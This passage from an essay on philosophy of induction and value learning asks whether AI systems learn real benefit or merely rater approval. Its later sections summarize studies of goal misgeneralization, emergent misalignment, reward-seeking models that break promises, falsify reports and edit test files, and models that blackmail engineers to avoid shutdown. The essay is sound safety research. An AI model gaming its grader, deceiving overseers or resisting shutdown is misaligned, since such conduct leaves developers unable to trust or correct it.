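In 1990, Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and size. Each thing is a point in this space, and a region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

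Green passes this test and grue fails it. Stones can be placed in a space with two dimensions, the wavelength of a stone's color and the date when someone first examines it. A green stone (520 nanometers) first examined in 2039 and a blue stone (470 nanometers) first examined in 2060 are both grue. A tenth of the way from the first to the second is a 515-nanometer stone first examined in early 2041. That stone is green, so it isn't grue.

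Gärdenfors's answer depends on the choice of dimensions. In a space that used a grue–bleen scale instead of wavelength, grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors replies that people don't choose their dimensions freely, because perception supplies the basic ones. His answer is therefore partly a refinement of Quine's.

To apply the test to the three value functions, we place each plan by its real benefit, b, and how hard it is to follow. Under V3, a plan is good if it is helpful and easy to follow, or harmful and hard to follow. The line from an easy plan with b = +3 to a hard plan with b = −5 can pass through plans that are harmful but still easy to follow, which are bad under V3. So the good plans under V3 don't form a convex region.

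V2 is harder to exclude. Plot plans by real benefit b and apparent benefit a. The good plans under V1 are those with b above zero, and under V2 those with a above zero. Each set fills half of the plane and is convex. The same is true of every mixture

V_w = w·b + (1 − w)·a

where w is the weight on real benefit. Since a and b are equal in every checked plan, all these mixtures fit the checked verdicts perfectly. They give the grid plan a score of 8 − 13w. A system choosing among the four plans in the earlier example would prefer the grid plan to the bus route whenever w was below 2/13, or about 0.15. Convexity therefore removes V3 but leaves a continuous range of rivals between V1 and V2.

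### Direct measurement

Scorzato builds on Gärdenfors's idea, but applies it only to what people can measure. He starts from a trick that undermines most attempts to count a theory's assumptions. Consider a weight on a spring. One law says that force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), and another that the spring pulls back in proportion to how far it has stretched (F = −kx). Now define

Ξ = (F − ma)² + (F + kx)²

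Squares are never negative, so Ξ is zero exactly when both laws hold, and the whole theory can be written as "Ξ = 0". Any number of laws, however contrived, can be packed into one symbol this way. Grue similarly packs a clause about time into a single word.

Scorzato objects that a theory must also list the quantities it assumes people can measure directly. He requires a single direct measurement to give a central value with a convex range of error around it, as when a thermometer reads 20 ± 1 degrees. Someone who reports that a room is "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees" has combined several measurements or inferred the answer from something else.

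Suppose a gemologist examines a green stone very close to *t*, using a clock that could be a minute off. In ordinary terms, the result fits in a single box, with the stone green and the time within a minute of *t*. In Goodman's terms, it splits in two, because the stone is either grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and examined after. A box large enough to cover both cases would also include a grue stone examined after *t* and a bleen stone examined before it, which are both blue and so ruled out by the measurement. A box covering only one case would specify the time more precisely than the clock can measure it.

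Scorzato argues that people are free to choose which words they treat as basic, but much less free to choose what they can measure. If another community tried to build an instrument that detects grue directly, it would need new physical laws and at least one new observable quantity to match the accuracy of ordinary color measurements. The grue theory would then have more assumptions than the green theory.

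He therefore measures a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest statement of its assumptions among all equivalent formulations. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and make the same things measurable to the same precision. Rewriting a theory as Ξ = 0 preserves its logic, but measurements of Ξ may not have convex errors, in which case the short version is not equivalent to the original.

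Convexity alone would be a poor rule for choosing theories, because it would exclude good theories that use unmeasurable quantities, such as the wave function of a quark, and allow a crude law with a long list of exceptions. Scorzato therefore combines it with complexity. He offers the combination as a description of how scientists choose theories and does not try to show that the theories they choose are more likely to be true.

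His condition works well against V3. If engineers can measure a plan's benefit as +6 ± 1, and the plan is at the limit of what a rater can follow, its V3 score is either +6 ± 1 or −6 ± 1, which is a split result.

The condition may weaken the case against V2 more than it strengthens it. Developers can measure apparent benefit by asking raters, and for the grid plan they would get about +8 ± 1, which is a convex result, but nobody has an instrument that would measure the plan's real benefit as −5. A defender of V1 could treat real benefit the way physicists treat the quark's wave function, as an unmeasured quantity that explains many measured ones, such as deaths, incomes and reports of pain. But this requires an accepted theory connecting the measurements to real benefit, and people disagree about that theory even for ordinary plans.

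Quine thought that ethics had nothing like measurement. *Quine on Ethics* (1998) summarizes his view as being that science responds to observation and ethics doesn't, which makes ethics "methodologically infirm". One reply is that people do make moral observations. A passerby who sees a man kick a sleeping dog judges that it is wrong without working it out from a principle. Such a judgment can also lead someone to give up a principle.

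On this view the person is the measuring instrument. Every instrument has a range, but scientists can sometimes measure beyond it. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so physicists measure lower temperatures with other thermometers, which they have checked against mercury ones at temperatures where both work. They trust the new thermometers at lower temperatures because they have a well-tested theory of how they work. An AI system that agrees with people about bus routes has passed the same kind of check, but we have no comparable theory of why its verdicts should stay accurate for the grid plan.

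### What raters mean by "good"

So far the question has been which value function a learner will project. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a related problem about what the people who gave the examples meant. The philosopher Marcus Arvan has since applied this problem to AI.

Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called *quus*:

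- x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57.
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

When the person now works out 68 + 57, they say 125. A skeptic asks how they know they meant *plus* all along and not *quus*, which would make the answer 5. Every sum they had done before fits both. They may remember a general rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, but the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

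Kripke argues that a person's disposition to say 125 doesn't establish that they meant plus. People have finite dispositions, while addition covers numbers too large for anyone to think about. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition and gets it wrong. The same objection applies to raters. If they are disposed to call the grid plan good, and their dispositions fix what "good" means, then V2 is what they meant and approving the plan wasn't a mistake.

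David Lewis proposed a solution in the 1980s. There is a property for every collection of things, however miscellaneous, but Lewis held that some properties are more *natural* than others. The most natural are fundamental ones such as mass and charge, and the rest are less natural the longer their definitions in fundamental terms. On his view, the correct interpretation of someone's words must fit how they use them and also favor natural meanings. Plus is more natural than quus, so if a person's sums fit both, that person means plus.

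Lewis's account gives some support to V1. V2 measures apparent benefit, which is what a careful reader would *take to be* a real benefit, so its obvious definition contains V1's and adds a reader. If that is right, raters who call the grid plan good mean what V1 measures and are wrong about the plan, as the intended extension requires.

A network trained on speakers' verdicts might still not learn V1. Lewis's principle concerns how to interpret speakers correctly, whereas training adjusts a network to predict scores. A network could predict approval from a plan's tone and layout without representing benefit. In that case, defining V2 in terms of V1 would have no bearing on how hard V2 was to learn.

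### Whether moral terms have a shape

Lewis's answer works best if the things people call good share something that can be stated without moral words. Some philosophers deny that they do. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* traces this view to a 1981 paper by John McDowell. McDowell accepted that moral facts *supervene* on other facts, meaning that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. But he argued that one could list any number of kind actions in non-moral terms and still find no non-moral way to group exactly those actions. To see why they belong together, one might already need to understand kindness. Later philosophers called this lack of a non-moral pattern *shapelessness*.

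A simple case shows why the idea is attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that a remark's being funny can be a reason to make it on one occasion, a reason not to on another, and no reason at all on a third. A learner that tracked only whether remarks were funny could not learn from that alone when there was reason to make them.

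Supervenience guarantees some true generalizations. In principle, one could write a complete description of every possible good action and join the descriptions with "or". Neither side in the debate counts the result as a moral principle, because it is enormously long, contains irrelevant detail and explains nothing. A learner that needed such a list could not judge a case that wasn't on it.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024, first published in 2000), describe how much moral judgments depend on non-moral information. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that it also led to many more deaths.

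They use this dependence to argue against shapelessness. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples, then apply it to new cases in ways other speakers recognize as correct. If right actions had no non-moral pattern in common, nobody could learn the word, and agreement on new cases would be a coincidence. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) describes as a platitude their premise that words apply to things because of how those things are, but still offers a limited defense of shapelessness against the argument.

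McDowell's side can answer that learners share more than the examples. A child who already cares about other people and knows what it is like to be hurt may see similarities that a description in neutral terms would miss. This explains how people learn moral words, but it also suggests that a learner without those feelings may not see the same similarities.

The disagreement depends partly on which version of shapelessness is meant. On the modest version, the meaning of a moral word doesn't contain a non-moral pattern, but someone who knew which actions were right might still discover one. On the strong version, there is no such pattern. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. He also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not special to values. Pains, for example, may have nothing in common that can be stated without psychological words, since quite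 different physical states might play the same role in different creatures.

Väyrynen's point removes one reason to doubt that machines can learn value words. Image classifiers learned to recognize a bus from examples, without anyone writing down a rule. If value words lack a simple definition in other terms, they may still be no harder to learn than many words that networks handle well.

The learning argument shows at most that the examples share *some* pattern. This does not decide between V1 and V2, because the checked plans fit both. A child who learned "good" from those plans alone could have learned either.

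Philosophers also disagree about how far moral skill extends. Some argue that a person can judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations matter morally and they interact in regular ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others reply that moral wisdom is a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in completely new ones. On the second view, a wise and well-informed person might judge every ordinary plan correctly but have no reliable judgment about the grid.

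### Communities with different moral words

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth as an objection to views like Boyd's. In it, another planet is just like Earth, except that its people apply the word "right" to somewhat different actions. On Earth, use of the word mostly follows the consequences of actions, while on the other planet it mostly follows strict duties. If each community's word refers to whatever guides its use there, the two communities are talking about different things. But most people feel that a visitor from Earth who said "that isn't right" would be disagreeing with the locals.

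Moral words seem unusual in this respect. If the people on the other planet used "red" for a slightly wider range of shades, we would say their word meant something slightly different, and we would have nothing to argue about.

Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, used Lewis's idea to explain the difference. If moral rightness is a highly natural property, both communities can refer to it even though each misapplies its word in some cases. Shades of color are not especially natural, so what a color word refers to depends on how its speakers use it. Dunaway and McPherson also offered a version for people who doubt that such properties exist. It explains why the word's reference seems stable without assuming that it is.

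Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, gets a similar stability from a theory of what gives thoughts their content. On this theory, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes their thoughts and actions most reasonable. Given some moral assumptions about what is reasonable to do, people who apply "wrong" differently can still use it to refer to the same thing.

All this would support the assumption that "good" has a correct application to the grid plan, even if raters would get it wrong. But people can refer to something and still be wrong about it, as they were for centuries when they believed that whales were fish. An AI system could likewise have a concept that refers to goodness and apply it wrongly to every plan that is too long to follow.

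Matti Eklund raised a deeper challenge in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Imagine a community with a concept, "ought-star", that guides what they do as "ought" guides what we do, but applies to different actions. When we say that people ought to do one thing and they say that people ought-star to do another, both statements could be true. If we ask which concept to use, we will answer that one *ought* to use "ought", and they will answer that one *ought-star* to use "ought-star". The dispute is symmetrical, like one between speakers of English and speakers of the grue language, and Eklund finds it unclear what it would take for reality itself to favor one side.

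His tentative solution is that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Two concepts with the same role would then have to apply to the same actions, so there could be no true alternative of this kind. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises the practical question in a form that doesn't depend on what words mean. Someone who knows everything about what is right, and about what is right by the other standard, still has to decide which to consult when they act. Someone who knew only what is right by the other standard would be practically as badly off as someone with false moral beliefs.

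That is a fair description of a system that uses V2, which can recommend the grid plan without any factual mistake.

### Whether different learners find the same categories

The closest counterpart to natural kinds in AI research is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in the early 2020s. The hypothesis is that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same high-level categories, because the world makes those categories useful. For example, collisions between the molecules of gas in a balloon soon scramble the details of their motion. To predict anything about the balloon from across the room, a learner needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Almost any capable learner would therefore arrive at the concept of temperature, whatever its internal design.

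There is some evidence of such convergence. Buckner cites comparisons in which image-recognition networks and monkeys' visual systems seemed to recover similar features at comparable stages of processing. In another study, people looked at images that seemed like nonsense and chose the label a computer would give each one. They did much better than chance.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared picture of reality. Using images and their captions, they compared which items a vision model and a language model treat as similar, and found that better language models matched vision models more closely. But the score reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or reflected large differences that still need explaining.

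Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. An adversarial image designed to fool one network often fools others, and even leads them to the same wrong label. Buckner discusses a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that explains why. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary images well. When the researchers removed features that people can't recognize from the training images, the networks trained on them were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. So the networks had found patterns that people don't see but that do help predict the labels, and different networks had found the same ones.

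Such features weaken Quine's reassurance. Evolution may explain why people project green, but it doesn't rule out other categories that would work as well or better. Buckner suggests that such features may help explain how networks predict protein folding so much better than earlier methods did.

Buckner adds that a feature can be useful for prediction without being a real property of the thing being studied. *Artifacts*, such as the lens flare in a photograph, fall between signal and noise. The flare carries information about where the lights are, but its shape comes partly from the lens. Buckner's suggested tests include trying several methods on the same data to see whether a feature keeps appearing, and checking whether intervening on the feature changes anything else.

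Raters may introduce an artifact into the training data by favoring plans with polished summaries. A polished summary is real evidence about a plan, since careful people often write clear summaries, but its effect on a rater's verdict comes partly from how people read. Varying the learning method would not expose this artifact if every network trained on the same raters. Developers might expose it by rewriting a bad plan's summary so that it reads well and checking whether the plan's score rises, though they could do this only for plans they already know to be bad.

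### Concepts that come from human text

Language models have an advantage over image classifiers. The models learn to predict a huge amount of human writing before raters judge any of their answers, so they may inherit human entrenchment along with human vocabulary. People write "green" often and "grue" only in philosophy. A model that predicts their writing needs to apply "green" to new cases as they do, and the same goes for "kind", "fair" and "harmful".

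Human writing is probably the strongest reason to expect a learner to have something like V1 available, because it describes many cases in which real and apparent benefit differed. Histories describe famines that followed admired reforms, and court records describe frauds that fooled careful investors. Even the everyday remark that something "seemed like a good idea at the time" depends on this difference. Since a and b often differ in the text, unlike in the raters' data, a model would need both concepts to predict the text well.

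People wrote about those failures, though, because somebody eventually noticed them. A concept such as "what people will think of the plan once the results are in" fits all of these cases, but it still differs from real benefit when nobody ever finds out what the plan did. The text also contains centuries of confident mistakes about who matters morally and what harms them, and a model has to learn those patterns too to predict the text.

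A learner can also have a concept of human values without being motivated by it. A historian can explain what a medieval code of honor required without wanting to fight a duel, and a swindler needs to understand what the victim cares about. A model could understand real benefit and still follow V2.

A good concept of real benefit makes it easier to train a system that acts on V1, because training only has to connect the concept to the system's choices, not build it from nothing. But a model trained on so much human writing will have an equally good concept of approval, and training on the checked verdicts rewards connecting either concept to the model's choices. If researchers found a clear representation of real benefit inside a model, they would know that the model could use V1. To learn whether it does, they would need to see what it chooses when V1 and V2 give different verdicts.

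## What trained models do when the data leave their values open

Researchers can see which of two goals a model follows if they use goals simpler than "good for people". They train the model on data that fit both goals equally well, then test it where the goals lead to different behavior.

### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that aimed for the coin would therefore have earned the same reward as one that aimed for the right-hand end, just as V1 and V2 give the same score to every plan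 that raters can follow.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in each level. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They think this could be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent does harm only by accident.

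The agents might instead have been heading for the tall wall behind the coin, and the researchers needed further tests to show that "move right" explained the behavior better. They acknowledge that goals they didn't consider might also fit. Every experiment of this type has the same weakness, because a test can distinguish only between goals that its designers thought of.

When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for it far more reliably in the test, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be. Agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level sought coins anywhere in the level, even though no training level had put one outside that fifth.

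This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach V1. Raters might need to judge only a few plans on which real and apparent benefit differ, provided that they judge those few correctly. Developers could include old investment frauds that looked sound at the time, labeled with what actually happened. However, the extra CoinRun levels only had to separate the coin from the end of the level. The old frauds would count against V2, but not against a value function that tracks what people think in hindsight.

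A small share isn't always enough, either. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer always led to the cheese.

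In a third game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth picking up. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

The researchers also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. This is a mistake only if the agent was meant to seek lines rather than yellow things. The training data don't favor either goal, so the result measures the agent's inductive bias. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested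 them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive generalization, which fits the earlier agent's preference for color over shape.

Unlabeled cases can also help. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up to the original experiment, one agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward there, and it pursued the coin. Those levels show that the coin is not always at the right-hand end, but they don't show which of the two is rewarded, so the preference for coins must have come from the learning method. Similarly, an AI system can study uncheckable plans without any verdicts on them and discover that real and apparent benefit sometimes differ, but it would still need some reason to pursue one rather than the other.

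### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

CoinRun agents had learned only their game. Language models have already learned a great deal before developers *fine-tune* them (train them further on a smaller dataset), and the results can be stranger than those in CoinRun.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to respond to general prompts in toxic and harmful ways. Researchers now call this effect *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

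The fine-tuning data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the person who is asking". Betley and colleagues ran two controls that help show what the models learned. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the broad misbehavior. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational, where providing the code no longer harms anyone. The models therefore seem to have generalized from the apparent intent behind the code and not just from the code itself. The change was only partial, since the fine-tuned GPT-4o still answered most questions normally.

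The same group later showed that narrow training can also teach a model something broad that isn't about harm. After they fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, it sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as an important recent invention. A rule about bird names alone would have fit every training example. A person who read the dataset might have guessed that it came from an old book, but probably wouldn't have predicted that the model would act as though the year had changed.

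Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and co-authors then looked into why models learn the broad solution when the narrow one is available. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which by default made the models misbehave on other subjects too. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers elsewhere. With both solutions in hand, they could compare them:

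- The broad solution was more *efficient*. It achieved a lower error on the training data for a change of a given size to the model.
- It was more *stable*, because small random disturbances to it raised the error less.
- It also had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text, which suggests that earlier training had already made it important.

This kind of stability suggests a low local learning coefficient, so "harmful in general" was apparently the simpler solution for these models, even though "harmful about medicine" requires a smaller change in behavior. An untrained network would not have had this simpler solution available.

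*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Both accounts could be partly right. But for developers trying to predict what a model will do on new subjects, it matters whether fine-tuning pushes the model toward a general idea of harm or weakens its safety training.

The penalty that produced the narrow solution used extra data to compare the fine-tuned model's answers on other subjects with the original model's answers, which the researchers treated as acceptable. Developers could apply a similar penalty to a system's verdicts on uncheckable plans, but this would only preserve the original model's verdicts on those plans, whatever they were.

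### What the grader wants and what the developers want

V2 follows the approval that training rewards. Its closest experimental counterpart is *reward-seeking*, in which a model represents the process that scores its outputs and acts on what it expects that process to reward. Reward-seeking differs slightly from the rater-predicting policy because the scoring process, or *grader*, is often an automated program. It raises the same problem, though, because a competent reward-seeker looks just like a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

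Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They described a fictional world in which, for instance, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A language model expanded each side of the story into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the tested model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

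The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, never how an AI behaves, so they give a model no behavior to imitate. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but capable models can recognize this as a test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user wanted.

Let R₁ be how often the model uses double quotes when the grader prefers them and the leadership doesn't, and R₂ how often it uses them when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

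Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Δ is positive when the model follows the grader over the leadership, negative when it follows the leadership over the grader, and zero when it favors neither. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a model already uses one style nearly all the time and so has little room to change.

Each copy had to learn two opposing preferences because an earlier version of the method, which taught only one, had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. A model that learned only about the grader could similarly adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users wanted the same thing.

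To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right target in most cases, but the user-pleasing version sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader and the user-pleasing version did move toward users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the method's zero point isn't entirely reliable, so changes in Δ are better evidence than its absolute size.

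The main experiment used four *checkpoints* (snapshots) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The researchers compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law on three choices of coding style, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the trend was not just growing sensitivity to authorities in general. However, the increase was smaller and partly uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

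Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and it could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The rates of broken promises were:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
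| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

These rates give a Δ of about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would probably check whether the code passed its tests. It then broke the promise. The result also held on a second task, in which the model had an incentive to falsify a report to regulators.

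The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% isn't evidence that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. On one coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted in the grader's favor by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned this way of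 cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit test files.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't encourage reward-seeking, or perhaps the documents didn't change how Olmo acted. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked.

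The evidence for a rising trend therefore comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks and before any safety training. Still, at least one real training run produced something similar to V2, a model whose honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

CoinRun suggests that developers should make training more varied, so that goals which lead to the same behavior in one setting lead to different behavior in another. This may not have the same effect on reward-seeking, because an agent that runs to the right loses reward when the coin moves, but a reward-seeker adjusts to whatever the new grader rewards.

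In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for the pressures that make some traits of a model more common during reinforcement learning, and tested it on actual training runs. The framework predicts that, with total computation held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

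As a crude example of how this could happen, suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the odds of every strategy that succeeds in it. The model can use habits that each work in only one environment, or it can work out what the grader rewards. The second strategy succeeds in every environment but starts out 100,000 times less likely than any of the habits.

If all 20 rounds use the same environment, the odds of the habit for that environment and the odds of reward-seeking both double 20 times, so reward-seeking remains 100,000 times less likely than the habit. If the 20 rounds are split evenly among ten environments, the odds of each habit double only twice, rising by a factor of 4, while those of reward-seeking still rise by a factor of 1,048,576. Relative to each habit, reward-seeking becomes 262,144 times more likely than it was, which makes it about 2.6 times as likely as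 any one habit.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In that model, enough diversity in training can make reward-seeking dominate by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. Real training could behave differently, because strategies in a real model aren't neatly separate and a strategy that the model never tries can't earn reward.

The argument also applies to doing what the developers intend. This strategy works in every environment where the grader is accurate, so varied training should favor it over narrow habits. But such training can't distinguish intent-following from reward-seeking when both receive full reward, and reward-seeking receives slightly more where the grader makes predictable mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a larger family of motivations that do as well in training as any motivation can.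 The essay does not treat such motivations as inevitable. It mentions *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that an unwanted behavior is acceptable for now. A model with good aims can then exploit a flawed grader while following instructions, so it loses less reward relative to a reward-seeking model.

### Teaching reasons

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its earlier tests put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learned that engineers were about to shut it down and that it could prevent this by blackmailing one of them. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

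*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's misbehavior in test dilemmas mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats, but the dilemmas required it to act on its own with software tools. The chats were consistent with both "behave well" and "behave well in chats". The researchers think that outside chats, the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

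They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas, which helped surprisingly little. Training on responses in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. In another dataset, a *user*, not the AI, faces a difficult choice, such as whether to get around a rule for a reasonable purpose, and the model gives careful advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior over three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, roughly words or parts of words.

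| Further training | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although it resembled the tests much less. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to follow its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

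Tests in other situations showed whether a model had learned the narrow lesson or the broader one. Training on the temptations lowered misbehavior in the dilemmas but did not reduce it in automated audits that covered many other kinds of conduct. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included artificial dilemmas, shows the same pattern. It almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

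Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves admirably, few of which resembled the tests. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't fully understand why the documents work better than chats with the same content. They also found that a trained model answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe, which suggests that it had learned some of the constitution as facts about somebody else.

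These experiments are evidence that training on a narrow set of cases can produce good behavior beyond those cases. A reason fits fewer rules than a verdict alone. "I won't blackmail him" fits many rules, including one about blackmail alone, but "I won't use his private life to force a decision that is his to make" applies to many other situations. It may also help that the model already knows from human writing how people who give such reasons tend to behave.

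But all the tests were checkable. People know that blackmail and framing someone for a crime are wrong, and the audits looked for misconduct that an evaluator could recognize. A model could have done just as well by learning to act and argue in ways that careful readers of the constitution would approve of. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its grader in environments that reward this.

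*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months later at the same company, gives a less favorable assessment. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measurement, but it draws on experience with many attempts, including ones that didn't work well enough to become a paper.

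A small dataset of insecure code can make a model behave worse in general, while a large dataset of good behavior may improve it only in places. One possible explanation is how much each example requires the model to change. A well-behaved model would rarely write insecure code for an unsuspecting user, so every such example pushes against its general disposition. Sonnet 4 already resisted temptation in 78% of the test dilemmas, so more examples of the same behavior gave it little to learn, and it could fit what remained with a small, local adjustment. The examples with ethical reasons would have required a larger change. No published work appears to have tested this explanation directly on both kinds of data.

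### Weak teachers and easy questions

Some researchers use stand-ins to study cases that people can't judge. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known design, *weak-to-strong generalization*, in 2023. A small model stands in for the human raters, and a much larger one for a future AI system more capable than those raters.

The experimenters train the small model, the teacher, on correct answers. It then labels new questions, making many mistakes, and the large model, the student, trains on those labels. For comparison, the experimenters also train a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

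share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap (15 of 20 points). A student that predicted its teacher perfectly would repeat the teacher's mistakes and score 60%. Any recovery is therefore evidence that the student learned something closer to the truth than to its teacher's opinion, in effect V1 rather than V2.

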